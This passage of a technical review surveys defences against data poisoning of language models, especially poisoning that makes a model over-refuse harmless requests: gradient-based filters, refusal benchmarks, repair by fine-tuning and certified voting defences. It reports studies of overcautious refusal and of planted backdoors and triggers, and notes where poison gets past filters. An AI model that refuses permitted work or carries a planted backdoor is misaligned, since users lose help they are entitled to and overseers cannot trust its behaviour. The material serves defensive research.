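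Apparently nobody has published a test of SEVER on a language model. The closest method is probably the one that *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested on Llama-2-7B. (They are not the team behind TextCloak.) Like SEVER, the method looks for poison in the gradients of individual examples, but it scores each example separately, before fine-tuning, and uses only part of the model's final layer.

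The score measures how evenly a gradient is spread over different directions. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones. They argue that a backdoor example has to train the model on both the ordinary task and the link between a trigger and a planted response, while a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned.

The filter caught all the poisoned examples and reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in all 16 tests, which covered four backdoor attacks on each of four question-answering datasets with 10% of the data poisoned. On the WebQA dataset, between 42% and 47% of the examples it removed were clean, but accuracy barely fell. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so a dataset of 52,000 examples would take less than an hour.

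These results show that filtering by gradient is practical for a model of this size, but not that it would catch poisoned refusals. Those refusals need no trigger and often use a response already familiar from safety training, so their gradients could look like those of clean examples. SEVER might instead flag legitimate refusals along with poisoned ones, because the gradients of both could point in the same direction.

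### Testing for refusals

Testing the finished model is the most reliable defence against classical availability attacks, because a check on clean data reveals a large loss of accuracy. With a language model, the developer has to test the behaviour that the attack degraded. Standard benchmarks, for example, did not reveal the over-refusal in Kim and Kim's models.

Several benchmarks measure refusals directly. XSTest consists of 250 harmless prompts that people wrote to sound dangerous. Automatic rewriting gives OR-Bench broader coverage of such prompts. In the 2026 comparison by Al Hasan and Biswas, refusal rates on OR-Bench differed widely between models.

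In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) produced a harder test by searching for harmless prompts that models are especially likely to refuse. GPT-4o rewrote existing prompts to add an alarming context, sensitive words or strong emotion, and checked that they were still harmless. The search kept and recombined the versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused most confidently. An example of this kind of prompt is a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode with flavour".

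The resulting test has 582 prompts. Across nine models, the average refusal rate was 85% higher than on the next most effective benchmark. This is a relative increase, so a 30% refusal rate on the older benchmark would correspond to about 56% on this one. When a system prompt told the models to refuse unsafe instructions, the difference grew to 140%.

Developers cannot use these rates to estimate how often a model refuses ordinary requests, because Wu and colleagues chose the prompts because models refused them. Their analysis suggests that models react to sensitive words and overlook the harmless context, much as Kim and Kim concluded. These benchmarks are therefore good for detecting safety training that makes models refuse too much.

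Small tests may fail to reveal poisoning. The poisoned OPT models refused everyday questions as well as alarming ones, so a developer has to test plenty of ordinary requests to detect the problem. Suppose a clean model refuses 1% of these requests and a poisoned model refuses 3%. In a test with 100 prompts, the expected numbers of refusals are one and three, and chance could easily reverse their order. With 2,000 prompts, the expected numbers are 20 and 60, which is a clear difference.

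The comparison model should also be fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, since fine-tuning on clean data caused most of the extra refusals that Souly and colleagues measured. But a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't make that model, and may have to compare with an earlier model or one trained on more trusted data.

A large test can miss refusals on a single topic. If one prompt in 500 concerns the topic and the model refuses 90% of those, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.18 percentage points. To find the problem, the developer has to report results separately for different subjects and groups of users, and the test has to cover the affected subject or group.

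*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty by auditing finished models for poison that has no trigger and is tied to one kind of task, such as summarising. But the poison in that study makes a model insert a particular name or sentence into its responses rather than refuse.

### Repairing a model that refuses too much

Nelson and colleagues also tested a way to repair SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each email and uses two thresholds to classify it as legitimate, unsure or spam. The attack raised the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so the filter might still rank most emails correctly. They therefore trained the filter on half of the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds.

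The new thresholds restored access to legitimate mail. The filter never classified it as spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But the filter also marked nearly all the spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the data, so the repair gave up much of the protection against spam.

Making a language model refuse less carries the same risk. A developer could weaken the internal direction that controls refusal in many chat models, but this general change would probably also make the model comply with more harmful requests. To avoid this, the developer has to change how the model separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

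Further training on harmless requests is meant to reduce over-refusal. Wu and colleagues used their search to create 3,000 training examples, each pairing a harmless but alarming prompt with a helpful response from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these examples produced up to 30% fewer over-refusals than training on the next best dataset. They also report a 46% reduction with direct preference optimisation.

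The improvements were smaller when a system prompt encouraged refusals, at 14% for fine-tuning and 40% for preference training. Wu and colleagues report that the model remained safe overall in both settings. The 30% figure compares two repair datasets, so it does not measure how much the model improved on its original state. The same search, guided by the same Llama model, produced both the test prompts and the repair data, so the repair may look more effective than it would be elsewhere.

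Other evidence on whether repair makes models less safe is mixed. Kim and Kim's least restrictive Llama model complied with slightly more harmful requests than the others, but Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation across different models between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. Repair therefore risks making a model less safe, but this does not seem inevitable.

None of these repairs was tested on a model deliberately poisoned to refuse. Wu and colleagues started from an ordinary released model, whose over-refusals came from its safety training. Their training prompts sound dangerous, so training on them might do little for a model that has learned to refuse everyday questions.

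Two studies offer indirect evidence on whether further training can repair poisoned models. Al Mamun and colleagues report that their attack survives later fine-tuning, including training on medical exchanges. By contrast, Souly and colleagues used only 100 corrective examples to greatly weaken a language-switching behavior they had planted.

The difference may be that the corrective examples directly contradicted the poison, while the medical exchanges probably seldom mentioned the targeted group. If so, a model that refuses everything should be fairly easy to repair, because every good answer to a harmless request counteracts the poison. To repair a model that refuses only one topic, the developer would have to identify the topic and then train the model on good answers about it.

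## Certified defences, from classifiers to generated text

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, as Koh and colleagues showed when they designed poison that got past five filters at once. A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated amount of poison cannot change a result, whatever the attacker does. Some proofs put an upper limit on a model's average loss, which an availability attacker tries to raise. Others show that one particular prediction cannot change. Researchers developed both kinds for classifiers, and extending them to generated text has been difficult.

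### A limit on the average loss

Steinhardt and colleagues studied a developer who discards outliers and then trains a linear support vector machine on the remaining data. The attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds poisoned data amounting to a fraction ε of the clean data. The researchers wanted an upper bound on the damage any such attack could do, including attacks not yet invented.

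Their ceiling is the same kind of limit that Suya and colleagues later used to explain why some data are harder to poison. It assumes enough data for a model's loss on test data to be close to its loss on the clean training data. Any choice of model parameters θ gives a ceiling:

U(θ) = (average loss on clean data) + ε · (largest loss on any example that passes the filter)

Suya and colleagues used the clean classifier as θ, while Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the θ that makes the sum smallest. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example that the current model gets most wrong and adjusts the model to fit it better. The examples it finds also make a strong attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the ceiling allows, the ceiling is tight.

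Tests of the method used an oracle filter, which measures distances from the true class averages. No real developer knows these averages. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data (a poison rate of 23%), none of the attacks tested raised the error rate above 4%, either for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart or for telling dogs from fish. The certified upper limits on the error rate were higher, at 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. Film reviews were much harder to protect. Poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even with the oracle filter. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive or negative, which gave the attacker many ways to build a harmful example that looked normal.

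The protection largely disappeared when the filter had to estimate the class averages from poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error rate rose from 1% to 40% for the digits and to 22% for the animals. The poison moved the estimated averages, so the filter measured distances in the wrong direction and accepted examples that the oracle would have rejected. The researchers could still certify both image datasets when the poison was at most 5% of the clean data.

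These ceilings hold only for convex losses. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and an attacker might steer training into a bad one. Computing a ceiling also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for comparing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed model.

### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) protects individual predictions, and its proof works for any kind of classifier, including deep networks. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many shards, based only on the example itself. For images, the shard number was the remainder after dividing the sum of the pixel values by the number of shards. The researchers then trained one model on each shard, with fixed random seeds so that the same shard always produces the same model. The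 models vote on each image, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or deleting a training example changes only one shard, and therefore at most one vote. A changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. The result is therefore safe against k changes if:

lead ≥ 2k + 1

If 20 models vote 15 to 5, four changed votes leave the winner ahead by 11 to 9, but a fifth produces a tie, so k is 4. If the tie-breaking rule favours the original winner, the result survives the fifth change too. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since the altered version may belong to a different shard.

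The developer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned, or even whether any are. If the actual data differs from a clean version by at most four changes, training on the clean version would have led to the same answer.

The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which the method still classifies half of the test images correctly with a guarantee:

| Training data | Shards | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
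|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (39,209 traffic signs) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With S shards, the vote can never tolerate more than S/2 changes, so a strong guarantee needs many shards, which leaves less data for each model. On MNIST with 3,000 shards, each model saw about 20 digits and was wrong half the time, yet the vote was right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee covers nine changes, or 0.018% of the data, and the vote's accuracy is 70%, while a ResNet-18 trained on all the images reaches about 95%. Adopting this defence would reduce accuracy more than most of the classical attacks on deep networks could.

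### Random samples and random labels

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a similar guarantee for bagging, an older method in which each model trains on its own random sample of the data. These samples can overlap, so one poisoned example may reach several models, but a small sample seldom contains any poison. If an attacker alters r of n training examples and each sample has m examples, the vote is safe as long as:

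(1 − r/n)^m > 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2

The left side is the chance that a sample contains no poison. On the right, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of models that vote for the leading class and the runner-up.

In their main example, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models, each on a sample of 100 of the 60,000 digits in MNIST. If an attacker alters 100 of the 60,000, a sample has an 85% chance of containing none of them, so the vote is safe wherever the winning label leads by more than about 31 percentage points. The certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the vote is right and the attacker provably cannot change the result, was 91.1%. Three earlier certified methods, one based on differential privacy, certified nothing against 100 poisoned examples, even on the easier task of telling 1 from 7. The guarantee for bagging holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because 1,000 models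 give only an estimate of the true vote shares.

In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) proved slightly stronger guarantees for bagging. They also adapted it for developers who trust part of their data, by training every model on all the trusted examples and drawing only the others at random.

All these proofs allow the attacker to choose different poison for every test image. An availability attacker has to spoil many predictions with a single poisoned dataset, which is harder, so the certified accuracies probably understate the protection against availability poisoning. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) later calculated how many predictions one attack on bagging could change at once.

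An attacker who can only flip labels is easier to defend against. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) used randomised smoothing. In principle, the developer makes many copies of the dataset, flips each label in each copy with a fixed probability, trains a classifier on every copy and takes a vote. The random flips already change so many labels that a few more make little difference to the vote. For linear classifiers, the researchers could calculate the outcome of the vote directly, without training a classifier on every copy.

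Levine and Feizi report that this method tolerated 175 flipped labels for half of the test images on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST. Their own version for label flips tolerated 392 on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST. In that version, every model is trained on all the images but only the labels in its own shard, so it can learn what the images have in common from the whole dataset. A specialised form of the method for telling only 1 from 7 tolerated 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, with 95.5% accuracy. The two digits look so different that the models needed very few labels to tell them apart.

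### The lethal dose conjecture

The contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggests that a task is easy to protect if a model can learn it from little data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a general rule in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. If even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, then no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples, up to a constant factor, in a dataset of N. If a task needs 100 examples and the dataset has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 500.

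If N/n of the N examples in a dataset are poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one of them on average, so a learner that collects just enough data for the task will pick up some poison more often than not. The rule also implies that voting is close to the best possible defence. A developer who makes each shard just large enough to learn from gets N/n shards, and the vote can then tolerate poison in a fixed fraction of them.

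Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a few simplified tasks. In one, the learner must memorise the answers to m unrelated questions. It needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen any particular question, and an attacker can ruin its answer to that question by changing about 1/m of the data. This resembles the refusal experiments on chosen topics, where a narrower target needed less poison.

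They also tested the idea in practice by training on randomly varied versions of the images, which helps a model learn from less data. On CIFAR-10, models needed half as many images to reach the same accuracy, and the vote tolerated about twice as many changes. On traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third as many images, and the vote tolerated more than three times as many changes.

The conjecture concerns one prediction at a time. Suya and colleagues argue that it may overestimate the power of indiscriminate attacks, because poison that spoils one prediction may not work against another, and a single poisoned dataset may not be able to spoil both.

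Pretraining should help with certification, since a pretrained model can learn a new task from few examples. Jia and colleagues found that features from a network pretrained on ImageNet greatly improved bagging's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They had to assume that nobody had poisoned the pretrained network, and a developer who fine-tunes someone else's language model would have to assume the same about that model.

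### Certificates for ordinary training

Voting requires many models. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead calculated how far poisoned data could shift a single model during ordinary training (*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*). For each parameter, their method keeps an interval that contains every value the attacker could give it.

Suppose a batch has ten examples, each pulling a parameter upwards with a strength of 1. The developer limits every pull to a strength of 2 in either direction, which is called clipping. An attacker who replaces one example can then make the average pull anything from 0.7 to 1.1. At the next step, the parameter could be anywhere in an interval, so the method has to account for the pulls at every value in it, and the interval widens. After training, the developer looks for the worst model within the final intervals. Clipping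 is necessary only if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, because without it one such example could pull without limit.

Sosnin and colleagues applied the method to data on energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving. The guarantees are valid but can be very loose, because the method assumes the worst poisoned examples for each parameter separately, and no single set of examples is likely to be the worst for all of them.

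An exact calculation avoids this looseness but is possible only on a tiny scale. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which examples the attacker changes. A solver finds the most damaging attack and proves that no other attack does more damage.

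The models had a single linear layer and were trained on between 80 and 320 examples. On an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it gave a valid but inexact limit. Interval-based methods certified 0% accuracy in all of these tests.

In one test, a denial-of-service attack altered the target values of 50 of the 320 examples in a medical dataset, which made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. This is an availability attack in the classical sense, and the solver found the worst possible version of it. But the model had only ten input features, whereas a small language model has a billion parameters.

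Both approaches also assume fixed initial parameters and a fixed order of training examples, so the guarantee applies to one particular training run.

### Why a vote does not fit generated text

Voting can work with models of any size, so it is the most promising of these defences for language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* why the proof for classifiers does not carry over directly to generated text.

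A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so a proof that poison cannot change the fifth token assumes that the first four stay the same. If poison changes the second token, the models vote on the fifth in a different context, and the proof no longer applies.

Voting on whole responses would avoid this problem, but there are too many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. Twenty models might all give good answers to a question and still produce 20 different texts with one vote each. No answer would have a lead, so the defence could not certify any of them.

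The proof for classifiers also treats every change in output as harmful. That makes sense when the predicted label changes from stop sign to speed limit sign, but a generated answer that begins "You should" may be just as good as one that begins "To do this".

Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two guarantees. A response is *stable* against k changes to the training data if no such changes can alter any of its tokens. It is *valid* against k changes if no such changes can make the models produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Stability rules out any change to the response, even harmless rewording, while validity rules out only the outputs the developer has specified in advance.

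Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of an answer about which US state grows the most pineapples. Twelve choose "Hawaii", six choose "The" and two choose "Sorry". Three changed votes could tie "The" with "Hawaii", so the first word is stable against only two changes. An attacker who wants "Sorry" to win needs at least five changed votes just to tie it with "Hawaii", so the first word is valid against four changes with respect to "Sorry".

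To certify a longer text, the models vote on one token, add the winner to the text and vote on the next. The whole text is no more secure than its least secure token. The models can also vote on phrases of several tokens at once, which saves time when certifying validity, but long phrases split the votes.

### Tool calls and the cost of 500 models

Ghitu and Wicker's strongest result concerns tool calls, in which a language model requests an action from other software. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a separate adapter on each shard for OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. They counted all the other valid tool calls as harmful outputs to rule out.

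The median response tolerated 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the training data. The maximum for 500 shards is 250, so nearly all the models must have agreed in at least half of the test cases.

The task is much closer to classification than to conversation. The dataset covered 150 tools, and a correct call has a fixed form, so the models' votes are not split among many wordings. The certificate shows only that poison cannot change the call, which may still be wrong. The vote chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

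Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. A developer with enough hardware could cut the time by running them in parallel, but would still need 500 models' worth of computation. The researchers also tried adapting only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation in the earlier ones. This was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median tolerance to 163 changes.

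### Open-ended answers

For conversation, Ghitu and Wicker split preference data from Anthropic into 20 shards and applied direct preference optimisation to OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. For validity, the text to rule out was the helpful but potentially unsafe response in each pair. The table gives the range across the three models:

| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a stable first token | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
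| Average number of stable tokens | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Prompts where the unsafe response's first token is ruled out | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average number of tokens before the unsafe response becomes possible | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |

With 20 shards, the vote can certify against at most nine changed examples, and only when nearly all the models agree. Even against a single changed example, the stable part of a response was only about six tokens long, shorter than most sentences.

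A run-off, in which the models vote again between the two leading tokens, improved stability. It certified the first token for 42% to 62% of prompts at k = 9, and about eight tokens at k = 1. Validity improved more when the researchers certified 100 prompts together, since one poisoned dataset then has to work on many prompts. This collective certification still protected 93% to 99% of prompts at k = 9, and the safe stretch was at least 21 tokens long. An availability attacker also has to affect many prompts with one poisoned dataset, so the collective figures are more relevant to availability poisoning than the per-prompt ones.

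Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training. But their fine-tuning test used 25 times as many shards and a far narrower kind of output, either of which could explain the difference.

They also tried a real attack, using the method from *PoisonBench* to poison 10% of the preference data so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen name. At the higher of two randomness settings, OLMo-1B mentioned Tesla 48.9 percentage points more often than a clean model did. With a vote among 20 models, the increase was 5.7 points. The vote reduced the attack's success for every model and name tested, although 10% poison is far more than any of the certificates cover.

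Voting may not be the only reason the ensemble resisted the backdoor. To keep the total amount of training equal, the researchers trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 voting models for 250. A model trained so briefly may not have learned the backdoor at all. Testing a single model trained for 250 steps on one shard would have shown how much the vote contributed.

### Certified budgets and tested attacks

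The lowest poison rate in the OPT experiment was 1% of 52,000 examples, or 520 refusals. That is more than twice the 249 changes that Ghitu and Wicker certified for tool calls, and far above the nine they certified for conversation. At the highest rate, the attacker replaced 5,200 answers.

More shards would not easily close the gap. Even a unanimous vote needs at least 2k + 1 shards to tolerate k changes, so if a share r of the data is poisoned, each shard can have at most about 1/(2r) examples, however large the dataset is. A poison rate of 0.5% allows 100 examples per shard, as in the tool-call test. A rate of 1% allows 50, and a rate of 10% only five. A model might learn to call the right tool from 50 examples, but probably not to be a good general assistant. This calculation also assumes that replacing an answer affects only one shard, which requires the assignment of examples to shards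 to be based only on the instruction.

A vote offers no protection when the attacker supplies all the fine-tuning data, as in the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5. The certified budget of 249 does not cover these ten examples, because it counts differences from a clean dataset and here there is no clean data. Every shard would contain only refusals. A vote also does not help if the attacker trains the adapter and uploads it, as in the main experiments on chosen topics.

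An attack that exceeds the certified limit may still fail, because the proofs assume that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a shard's model. One refusal among thousands of good answers is likely to do far less. How much a vote helps should depend on whether the harm comes from the number of poisoned examples or from their share. If a developer divided the 52,000 examples among 20 shards, each would have 2,600 examples, including about 26 refusals. The share would still be 1%, so if the share determines how often a model refuses, all 20 models would refuse about as often as one trained on all the data. Backdoors depend more on the number of examples. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 to plant one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and splitting these among 20 shards would leave each model with only about three to five. A vote should therefore work better against backdoors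 than against general over-refusal, but no published experiment seems to have tested it against either kind of refusal poisoning.

### Certificates that a refusal can satisfy

The validity results on preference data only rule out unsafe answers, so a model that refused every request would pass. To certify protection against over-refusal, a developer would have to treat refusals of harmless requests as the harmful output, which Ghitu and Wicker did not test.

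Stability covers refusals because it rules out any change. The short certified stretch is less of a weakness here than for other attacks, because most refusals begin in the first few words. A guarantee that the opening cannot change would prevent many of them, but not a response that starts to answer and then declines.

High stability can be a sign that models are refusing to answer. When the models voted on phrases of five tokens, Ghitu and Wicker were surprised to find that later phrases were more stable than earlier ones. The responses showed that the models often gave the same stock apology or refused to answer, which made their votes agree. They add that the effect grows with more shards, because each model has less training data. A developer who compared defences by certified stability alone might therefore choose one whose models refuse most often.

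Voting on tokens could also make refusals more common. Suppose six of 20 models begin with "Sorry" and the other 14 begin good answers with seven different words, two votes each. "Sorry" wins by six votes to two, although 70% of the models would have answered. Its four-vote lead is large enough to certify the refusal as stable against one change to the training data.
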